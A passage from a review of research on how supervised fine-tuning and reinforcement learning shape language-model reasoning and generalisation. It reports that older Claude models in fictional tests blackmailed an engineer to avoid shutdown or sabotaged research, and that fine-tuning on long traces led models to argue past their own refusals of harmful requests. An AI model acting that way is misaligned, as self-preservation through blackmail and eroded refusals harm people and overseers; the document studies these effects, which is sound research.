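Yang and colleagues concluded that most of the gain comes from imitating a format. Their case is strong for this model, because ten solutions cannot cover the mathematics in five tests, and wrong answers in the training examples barely reduced the gain. But disordered or garbled solutions reduced it by about half, and reasoning that didn't match its answer reduced it by about two thirds, although these examples still looked like worked solutions.

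The last row shows that format can affect what a model can compute. After training on ten bare answers, the model stopped writing out its steps and did far worse than before. The steps matter here for the same reason as in the path-finding puzzle.

More examples of the same kind helped little. The average on four tests was 62.4% with two examples from each of several problem sets and 65.3% with ten, and it never got above 64.2% with larger numbers, up to 2,500. Yang and colleagues suggest that imitating a format soon stops improving results. But the teacher was a tuned version of the same model and scored only a few points higher than its student, 61.0% compared with 57.3% on a slightly wider set of tests. The student therefore had little left to learn from this teacher, even if SFT can teach more.

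### Correct human solutions and incorrect model solutions

Wrong traces can even be better training data than correct ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared solutions written by people with solutions from Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem and, where they could, picked one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The table shows the best accuracy, in per cent, that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, reached after training on each kind of solution.

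| Test | Human, correct | Model, wrong answer | Model, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (programming) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | none available | 16 | 36 |

Chandra and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the student learns more easily from text written by a related model. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions to the MATH problems and about 0.58 on the model-written ones, meaning the human text was much less predictable to it. When the larger Gemma model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 17% to 20%. A nine-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with correct model-written solutions. The human solutions therefore did badly partly because of their wording.

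The other reason is that much of the reasoning in the wrong solutions was right. Of ten solutions with wrong answers that the researchers read, six had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers had fundamental flaws. One of the flawed ones counted the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one in mathematics. Its cases overlapped, so adding them should have counted some choices twice, but it still gave the correct total of 9. Sorting solutions by their final answers therefore only roughly separates good reasoning from bad.

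To test worse errors, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them into the correct ones. As the share of these solutions rose from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 18% to 14%, 12% and 8%. The base model had scored 12% without any examples. All these mixtures had a starting loss below 0.6, so they were as predictable to the student as the good solutions. Familiar wording and a complete layout did not make up for reasoning that was bad throughout. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, where every operation has to be right to reach the target number. Training on correct traces gave about twice the accuracy of training on wrong ones.

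### Reinforcement learning after corrupted fine-tuning

All these experiments stopped after SFT. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, examined what happens when RL follows. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with one billion parameters, and school math problems from GSM8K.

To make the errors realistic, they sorted 601 wrong answers from an early RL run into six types, such as using the wrong operation, leaving out a step or introducing a number with no basis. A program then put one of these errors into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. If the original solution calculates that 6 × 2 = 12 students have brown eyes, the damaged version might use 8 × 2 = 16 instead and carry the 16 through to a wrong answer.

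The researchers combined the six types of error with two positions (the first or last equation), ten levels of damage (from 10% to 100% of the examples) and three pairings of trace and answer (both wrong, only the trace wrong, or only the answer wrong). That makes 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 360 settings, plus one with undamaged data. In each of the 361 settings, they fine-tuned the model on 6,913 solutions and then trained it with GRPO on the original GSM8K problems, for 40,000 steps with eight attempts each. Their main measure was pass@2.

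After SFT alone, accuracy fell steadily as more examples were damaged, from 43.61% with none damaged to an average of 13.80% with all of them damaged. After RL, it was about 60% at every level of damage. The worst setting scored only 0.04% after SFT, but after RL no setting scored more than 1.83 percentage points below the undamaged one.

Misra and colleagues then replaced the GSM8K solutions with three-line "form-only" examples. Each example has a question about the sum of two numbers, a trace with the sum, and a last line that repeats it as the answer. In the incorrect version, the sum is a random number, such as 26 for 655 + 115.

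| Fine-tuning before RL | Pass@2 after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| 6,913 correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct three-line examples | 60.93% |
| Eight incorrect three-line examples | 69.30% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches form and that the model discovers the reasoning through RL. The claim about SFT is well supported for this model and these problems, since eight wrong sums contain nothing about how to solve a word problem. An answer counted only if it came after a particular marker, and the model trained with RL alone wrote poorly formatted traces. Given 32 tries, it still solved 80.1% of the problems, less than 10 points behind the other models, so SFT had mostly made the model more reliable at producing an answer that counted.

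The 361 settings are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. The settings that combined a correct trace with a wrong answer did worst after SFT. Those models had learned to write a wrong number after sound working, and RL could correct that one habit across all problems. Part of the fall to 13.80% therefore came from wrong final answers rather than bad reasoning. The paper also reports almost no correlation between accuracy before and after RL, but accuracy after RL hardly varied across the settings, so there was little variation to predict.

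It is also unclear why three-line examples beat full solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions limits what the model later explores. But the data also differed in quantity, with at most 256 three-line examples against several thousand full solutions. Training on eight full solutions would have separated the effect of detail from that of quantity. The gap of more than 8 points between eight correct sums and eight incorrect ones is suspicious, because wrong arithmetic is unlikely to be an advantage. The gap may reflect variation between training runs. The general pattern looks more solid, since nearly all the sets of three-line examples, from 8 to 256, beat all 361 settings.

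The study covers one small model and an easy test, and its main measure allows two tries. Misra and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger models but leave testing that to future work. GSM8K's solutions contain no checking or backtracking, so the experiment does not test whether SFT can teach either.

### Whether structure is format or skill

When training on wrong traces helps, the model is evidently not learning facts from them, but it may still be learning more than their format. Suppose a trace shows x² − 5x + 6 = 0 being solved by trial and error. Substituting x = 1 gives 2 instead of 0, so that guess is rejected and the next is x = 2. If we change the result of the first test from 2 to 3, the trace contains a false statement, but it still shows how to test a guess and what to do when the test fails. A model that learned this could use it on other equations.

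The experiments by Li and colleagues fit this reading. Removing every "wait" lowered scores by about 3 points, while shuffling the steps and keeping the keywords lowered them by about 10. If the long traces had taught only a style of writing, the shuffled ones should have worked nearly as well. Yu and colleagues also describe evidence that leaving mistaken steps in the training data may help a model learn to check and correct itself.

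However, shuffling damages content too. A step in a shuffled trace may use a result that the trace has not yet derived, and steps taken from other problems are about the wrong subject. The experiment therefore shows that the steps have to follow from one another, but not whether the model learned a general procedure or just how one step leads to the next.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Yang and colleagues define format as the step-by-step solution procedure. *Style over Substance* (2025) found that models could learn about as well from traces that copied the patterns of successful reasoning but led to wrong answers. It counts changes of approach, which Li and colleagues call structure, among its stylistic patterns. On definitions as broad as the first two, SFT does teach format, but that does not imply it teaches no skill, because knowing when to abandon an approach is a large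 part of being good at mathematics.

A more serious objection is that the model may have known these procedures already. A single word can be enough to trigger one. In an example of budget forcing from *s1*, the fine-tuned model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop when the software added "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and found three. "Wait" does not explain how to check a count, so the model must already have been able to do it. But it had already been fine-tuned on long traces, so the example does not show whether it learned to recount from those or from pretraining.

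### What the base model brings

The gains vary with the base model, as they should if the ability comes from pretraining. Yang and colleagues trained several base models on the same ten correct solutions. The last column shows the results for the developers' own tuned version of each model. All figures are average accuracy on six tests, in per cent.

| Model | Base | After ten examples | Developers' tuned version |
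|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 3.9 | 15.8 |

The striking result with ten examples holds mostly for Qwen models. Ten solutions barely changed DeepSeek-Math-7B, even though it is also a mathematics model and its tuned version shows that it could do far better. The examples came from a Qwen model, so their wording probably suited the other Qwen models best, in line with what Chandra and colleagues found. Ten examples may also have been too little training to change the other models. Either way, we cannot assume that a handful of examples will teach every model the format, let alone the reasoning.

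Li and colleagues found a similar dependence with 17,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1. Seven of eight models improved noticeably, but by different amounts. On a set of olympiad problems, one answer from a fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight tries, and fine-tuning on correct long traces improved it only marginally. A model seems to gain most on problems it could already solve occasionally.

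We would expect this pattern if SFT brings out an existing ability, but also if it teaches a new procedure that relies on older skills. Similarly, a pupil who is confident with multiplication and subtraction can learn long division from a few examples, while one who is not may fail to learn it even from a hundred.

Evidence from inside the network is similarly ambiguous. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compares the internal features of models before and after SFT, and concludes that SFT repurposes the base model's reasoning capabilities and creates no new ones. When the researchers prevented training from changing the features that both versions share, the fine-tuned model did not reason at all. But directly strengthening the relevant features in the base model improved its performance by only 3.46%. Either this method is a crude way to bring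 out the ability, or the base model had the parts and still had to learn to combine them.

A procedure that a model has really learned should work outside the subject of its training examples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that this transfer depends partly on the base model, and that stronger models can learn backtracking from traces of an arithmetic game and use it elsewhere.

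## Whether fine-tuned reasoning carries over to new rules and subjects

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), Chu and colleagues changed the rules of two tasks after training. Further SFT made their model perform worse under the new rules, while RL made it perform better. The paper's title became the standard summary of how the two methods differ. Other researchers have since repeated such experiments with different data and longer training, and in several of them SFT carried over about as well as RL.

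### New card values and new directions

One task is the card game from the first section, in which the jack, queen and king change value after training. In the other, the model follows written directions through a real city, past landmarks such as restaurants. It is trained to turn by compass direction, such as "northeast", then tested on turning relative to the way it is facing, such as "slightly right". The prompt always states the current rule.

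Both tasks have a text version and an image version. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities.

The researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that handles both text and images, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the results after each change, in per cent.

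| What changed after training | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions (images) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour (images) | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City (images) | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The two rows for directions count correct single steps, not completed routes. The scores for other cities match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18, so the drop after SFT may be a single route.

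The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too steep to be explained by a loss of navigation skill, because even guessing at random among the four new directions should score higher. More likely, the fine-tuned model kept writing compass directions, which were no longer accepted as answers.

RL's advantage came partly from repeated checking, which had little to do with the rules. After a wrong answer, a checker reported the error and the model could try again. In the card game, Chu and colleagues found that RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round.

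RL also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model produced long, rambling answers and the checker could not extract anything to reward. They concluded that SFT was necessary to stabilise the output format. This may not hold for other base models, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through RL without SFT. Too much SFT was also harmful. RL could not restore a heavily fine-tuned model's performance under the new card values, and the model kept applying the old ones.

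### Why the fine-tuned models ignored the new rule

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model was trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", which the test prompts replaced with numbers, letters or symbols. As SFT went on, accuracy with the new commands rose briefly and then usually fell almost to zero, much as Chu and colleagues had found.

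To find out what the models had lost, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of each test. The prompt might tell the model to write 1 for "up", but the scoring program accepted only "up". In Sokoban, the fine-tuned models did almost as well on this version as on the original, so they could still play but were ignoring the new instruction.

This happens because the rule never varies in the training data. If a king is worth 10 in every example, a model that ignores the stated rule achieves the same loss as one that uses it. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the rule without changing the loss function. For each Sokoban example, they picked four random words as commands and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, they used several sets of values, such as 7, 8 and 9 for the jack, queen and king. The models then did far better with commands and card values they had never seen. They also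 failed the fake tests, as they should if they were using the rules in the prompt.

This explains why SFT failed but not why RL succeeded. Chu and colleagues also trained their RL models on a single rule, and those models still improved under the new one. RL did less damage to the model's ability to follow instructions, even though its prompts were equally narrow.

Varying the rule did not prepare the models for harder problems. Lin and colleagues trained them on 6 × 6 Sokoban grids with one box, with answers that gave only the correct moves. The models did much worse on 10 × 10 grids or with two boxes, and in the card game they did worse with five cards. Adding written reasoning to the training answers helped considerably. SFT with both varied prompts and written reasoning matched or beat RL on these tasks.

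However, the traces came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 answers per problem from this model and kept the correct ones. SFT taught a method that carried over, but RL had helped produce that method.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Changing the subject is a bigger change than changing the value of a king. In July 2025, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* tested whether training a model only on mathematics improves it at anything else. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. SFT used correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and RL used GRPO with rewards for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four tests of each kind.

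| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(For RL on other reasoning, the paper prints an average of 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

SFT seems to have carried over well to other reasoning, though most of the gain came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. The fine-tuned model also improved on science questions, but it did slightly worse on medical exam questions and worse at programming, where its score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. RL improved all four scores.

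The sharpest contrast is in the last column, which covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. On a test of telling facts from fabrications, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after SFT. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the fine-tuned model was probably not answering in the expected form. It also used its new habits where they didn't help. When the researchers asked for a resignation email to a boss, its output was full of "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively".

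The researchers also examined models released by other groups. They divided each model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics, so a negative ratio usually meant that the model had become worse outside mathematics. On tasks that don't require reasoning, all nine SFT models in their main comparison had negative ratios, while four of the five RL models had positive ones. On other kinds of reasoning, eight of the nine SFT models had positive ratios.

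This comparison is flawed because seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all five RL models started from base models. A model that already follows instructions well has more of that ability to lose. The ratio can also mislead when a model's mathematics barely improves, because the divisor is then small. This is the main reason that a second SFT model from the controlled experiment, trained on solutions without long traces, scored 741.5 for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the RL model.

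In the controlled experiment, RL and SFT used the same problems, but RL trained on many more answers. RL generated 16 answers to each problem, for a total of more than a million over 140 steps. SFT went through the data one and a half times, or about 70,000 answers.

### Eight passes through the data

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tested whether SFT had stopped too early. The researchers trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct long traces from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the result resembled the one from 2025. Mathematics improved a great deal, programming and science improved only a little, and instruction following worsened.

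Training then continued to eight epochs. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the base model. The answers grew much longer early in training, when the model kept returning to approaches that led nowhere, and later became shorter and more often correct.

An early version of a fine-tuned model can have the style of long reasoning without much of the benefit. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that SFT teaches only form. The researchers found the same dip and recovery with other random seeds, with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and in an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM. A 27-billion-parameter model from Google also ended with substantial gains, though its scores changed less regularly during training.

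More training could help because it repeats each solution or because it adds more steps. To separate the two, the researchers fixed training at 640 steps with a batch size of 32. They trained one model on about 2,500 examples eight times each, and the other on 20,000 examples once each.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 examples, eight times | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
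| 20,000 examples, once | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |

Repeating a small set of examples eight times gave better results on all three tests, including the two outside mathematics. If SFT mainly taught the model to memorise its examples, this repetition should have made transfer worse. The model overfit only when the researchers trained it for 16 epochs without lowering the learning rate. The decline was clearest when they also doubled that rate, and then even its performance in mathematics got worse.

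Short training explains only part of the 2025 study's results. On the test of facts and fabrications, the model trained for one epoch on 20,000 examples scored 75.2%, compared with 54.7% for the base model. The earlier fall to 2.3% therefore probably had more to do with how the answers were written and scored than with the number of epochs. Longer training also does not restore every model's performance. InternLM2.5-20B, from another developer, scored 51.1% on instruction following before fine-tuning and 46.9% after eight epochs.

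### What the solutions have to contain

The researchers also compared four kinds of training data, using about 20,000 examples of each and training for eight epochs. Three sets used the same mathematics problems. The first had long traces, the second kept only the finished solution from the end of each long answer, and the third had short solutions written by people, some with missing steps. The fourth set had long traces for the number game Countdown. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in per cent.

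| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, finished solutions only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, short human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

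Training on the human solutions made the model worse on every test in the table, even in mathematics. Anyone who used only this kind of data would find that SFT does not generalise. Training on finished solutions from a model gave better results but improved AIME scores only slightly.

Fine-tuning on Countdown traces raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, about half the gain from mathematics traces. The game involves only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it cannot have taught the model geometry or number theory. Its traces do contain trial and error, in which the model tries a combination, checks the result and goes back if it fails. Transfer was even stronger with traces from programming problems, which raised the AIME score to 60.3%.

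These gains show that Qwen3 did more than memorise solutions, but not that it learned to search from the traces, since it may have seen similar reasoning in pretraining. Results from InternLM2.5-20B give some reason to suspect that it did. Countdown traces raised InternLM2.5-20B's programming and science scores by four to five points but barely changed its mathematics scores, with AIME rising only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Mathematics traces raised its AIME score to 16.7%. The researchers suggest that a general procedure helps only a model that already knows enough of the subject. This comparison cannot show whether a base model that fails to benefit lacks the procedure, the mathematics or both.

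The results also depended on model size. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same mathematics traces. The largest improved across subjects, and the two middle ones improved less. The smallest gained little or got worse on every test, even in mathematics, and its answers stayed long to the end of training. The description of SFT as imitation of a style fits a model of this size well. Claims about SFT based on small models may therefore not apply to larger ones.

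### What carries over unwanted

Training on long traces also made the models less safe. All three models complied considerably more often when given 300 harmful requests after training on mathematics traces. Training on the finished solutions to the same problems increased compliance much less, so the difference came from the traces.

Before training, the Qwen and InternLM models often refused harmful requests in a sentence or two. Afterwards, a model might begin with a warning, reason that the request could be for educational purposes, and then supply the harmful details. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a search for phrases typical of such excuses matched 6.3% of answers before training, 31.0% after training on finished solutions and 67.3% after training on long traces. A search for fixed phrases will misjudge some answers, but the differences are large.

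The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and that it now treated its own refusal as one. If so, this too is transfer, since the same habit helps with a hard equation. It would also mean that a model can apply a procedure to new subjects without having learned when the procedure is appropriate.

### As many answers as reinforcement learning

As the first section reported, Hou and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics carried over about as well as RL when SFT had as many answers to learn from. They reached this result in stages, using SFT datasets that matched different parts of what RL had used. The table compares the resulting models with the RL model on twelve tests outside mathematics.

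| What SFT matched | Answers in the dataset | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All problems, one correct answer each | about 15,000 | Clearly below RL |
| Only problems that RL had solved at least once, one correct answer each | about 10,000 | Better than with 15,000 answers |
| The number of correct answers RL had found to each problem | about 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| The number of answers RL had generated, right or wrong | about 138,000 | About equal to RL |

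The largest dataset included about 98,000 wrong answers. These helped, presumably because many of their steps were right, as in the experiments with corrupted traces.

Surprisingly, 10,000 answers worked better than 15,000. The smaller set left out the problems the model had never solved during RL. SFT trains on such problems if they are in its data, but *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that RL leaves them out automatically, because GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every attempt fails.

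Lu and colleagues tested this with models that handle images. They had each model try every training example eight times and sorted the examples by the number of successes. Then they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to name objects in photographs, using only examples it had always got wrong. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 78.3% to 85.3%, but its accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects fell from 57.3% to 43.3%. Fine-tuning on examples of medium difficulty instead raised accuracy to 85.5% on photographs and 58.7% on artistic versions. SFT without the hard examples carried over better than RL.

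Recognising objects involves little reasoning, but Lu and colleagues report a similar advantage with written reasoning. Hard examples can also help, as the *s1* model improved more with selected hard questions than with random ones. Its tests were mainly in mathematics and science, so this result may be compatible with a loss in other subjects.

### Where the best answers came from

Hou and colleagues also varied the source of the answers, using Qwen3-14B, a stronger model than the student, and the student itself after RL. With one answer per problem, data from the RL-trained student carried over better than data from Qwen3-14B, but a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained student and 30% from Qwen3-14B did best. With 138,000 answers, the best of the three mixtures they tried had 90% from the RL-trained student, and the model trained on it did better than the RL-trained student outside mathematics.

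This is good evidence that the SFT loss does not prevent transfer. It is much weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because most of the best data existed only after RL, which had produced working solutions in wording close to the student model's own.

The advantage over RL also depended on the base model. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture averaged 42.6 outside mathematics, about the same as RL at 42.5. Half of the answers in that mixture came from Qwen3-14B and half from an RL-trained copy of the base model. Training on answers from Qwen3-14B alone gave 39.7, about three points lower.

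Part of the measured gap in transfer is still a gap in answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7% after RL but only 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%, and the SFT model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. The averages also include a planning test on which SFT on the RL-trained student's answers beat RL, 58.0% to 50.1%.

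### Rare solution methods

Training on more answers per problem might help because they include methods that a smaller dataset leaves out. To test this, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138, a few common and most rare. They then trained models on one, two, four or eight answers per problem. Models trained on more answers used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them.

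This supports the idea, from the worked example with methods A to D, that a model can learn several valid methods through SFT if the data contain them. But the evidence is a correlation. Hou and colleagues counted a method as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times. A method that appears 20 times in the smallest dataset would appear about 160 times in a dataset eight times as large, so the number of covered methods would rise even if no new method appeared. The benefit may come as much from more examples of each method as from a greater variety of methods.

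They also proved a result for a small one-layer network. Each training question can be solved by any of K methods, but each test problem can be solved by only one of them. After RL, the network generalizes to test problems for all K methods, while after SFT it generalizes to those whose method makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers. If the method's share is below 1/K, the network trained with SFT succeeds at most half the time. For K = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

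RL does so well here partly because the network starts out using all K methods equally often, and RL keeps them equal. A real model usually prefers some methods to others, and RL tends to preserve or strengthen those preferences, as the earlier example showed.

### Training on reasons for good behaviour

Transfer also matters for a model's behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of Anthropic's older Claude models. In fictional tests, a model with a goal and access to a company's email sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Other tests gave it an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

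Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave in situations similar to those in the test. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they trained on new answers that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But even these models did not improve on a broader automated audit of situations unlike the training data.

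Training on another dataset carried over much better. In its transcripts, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain and no actions to take. Training on 3 million tokens of this data lowered the rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of the more similar situations. The model also did better on the audit.

All of this training was SFT with the usual loss, so the difference in results came from the answers. In preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly better than before training. Using unfamiliar situations was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the explanations.

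Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This is not SFT in the sense used here, because it applies the next-token loss to whole texts, as in pretraining, instead of to answers to prompts. In one experiment it lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later RL. Making the RL tasks more varied, by adding descriptions of software tools the model did not need, produced a small further improvement.

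Kutasov and colleagues found that training on answers that showed only the right choice had a narrow effect, which carried over further when the answers also explained the choice. This resembles the pattern in mathematics, though behaving well is different from solving problems, and they do not fully understand why their methods work.

### Which of the 2025 results still hold

Chu and colleagues used SFT on short answers with one fixed rule. Their measurements hold for those conditions, since Lin and colleagues saw the same collapse in most of their runs. But SFT does not always lead to memorisation, because varying the rule in the prompt was enough to make models follow new rules.

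Whether RL transfers better than SFT from mathematics to other reasoning depends on how the two are compared. In one experiment, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compares them using the same 14-billion-parameter base model, problems, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, two in mathematics and three outside it. However, the total computation differed, and SFT had the advantage of training on solutions from a larger model.

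The 2025 finding that holds up best is that SFT on long traces can make models worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning. Even after long training, some models were worse at following instructions, and all three models in the safety test were more willing to help with harmful requests. This may depend more on how far training moves a model from its starting point than on whether the model has learned to reason.

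Reasoning learned through SFT carried over best when the base model was capable, the traces were complete and mostly sound, and training lasted long enough. When the test changed the rules, the training prompts had to vary them too. SFT also needed solutions to train on. In Lin's and Hou's experiments, where SFT matched or beat RL, most of the best solutions came from models that had already been trained with RL.

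## Whether either method makes new problems solvable

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested whether RL gives a model abilities it did not have, as people who think SFT teaches only form usually believe. They let models try each problem many times. The RL-trained models lost their lead over the base models when both had many tries, but a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's traces stayed ahead of its base model however many tries both had.

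### Base models with many tries

If RL makes new problems solvable, the trained model should keep its lead over the base model as k, the number of tries, grows. Yue and colleagues checked this mostly with RL models that other groups had released. For mathematics, these models had been trained from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per problem on six tests, which ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024. The prompts contained no solved examples that might have helped the base models with the format.

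On every test, the base models overtook the RL models when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its RL counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the RL models' initial lead of nearly 30 points eventually disappeared. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics with images, although the models in those tests had received instruction tuning before RL.

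The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| RL steps | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
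| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered the score at 256 tries by less than a point. The next 300 steps added about 3 points on a single try but lowered the score at 256 tries by more than 4. RL does not always reduce the share of problems a model can solve in 256 tries. When the researchers compared six RL algorithms early in training, their scores on new problems at 256 tries ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

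A model can become less likely to solve a problem in this way even if it never trained on that problem. Suppose it solves the problem 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries. If RL on other problems strengthens habits that don't suit this one, and the success rate falls to 0.1%, that chance drops to 23%. The drop barely changes average accuracy. The RL models' less random sampling explains only part of the narrowing, since they still fell behind the base model when Yue and colleagues raised their randomness to match.

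### Lucky answers and familiar solutions

The starting models also solved almost all the problems that the RL models solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

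Some of the base model's successes could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would get the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A real model's wrong answers are not spread so evenly, but lucky guesses are a greater risk with the base model because its answers vary more than the RL model's. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes get right without writing out any reasoning. On the 18 that remained, the base model still overtook the RL model.

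They also read the traces for the hardest of these problems. The base model had at least one valid trace for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL model for four of six. This sample is very small, but results on programming problems support the same conclusion, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of test cases.

The researchers measured perplexity to find out whether RL had produced solutions unfamiliar to the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, and it is higher for less predictable text. If a model gives every token of a text a probability of 0.5, the text has a perplexity of 2. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the RL model. The RL model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. The researchers concluded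 that RL had only made the model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already produce.

The perplexity evidence is the weakest part of their case, partly because it rests on two problems, but also because an average over tokens can hide the one step that matters. If a 1,000-token solution contains a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution could still have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never write it. The overlap between the sets of solved problems is better evidence because the base model found the answers to those problems itself.

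### Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces

Yue and colleagues then made the same comparison for SFT. They compared DeepSeek's fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from DeepSeek-R1 with the base model, an RL-trained version of it, and the Qwen developers' instruction-tuned version. The pass@k curve of the model fine-tuned on R1's traces was well above the base model's throughout. They concluded that distillation can give the student reasoning patterns it did not have, while RL of the kind they studied remains within the base model's limits.

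If these pass@k results are evidence that RL only sharpens what is already there, they are also evidence that SFT on good traces extended what the model could solve. SFT can still reduce pass@k, as it did when small models trained repeatedly on a single solution per problem.

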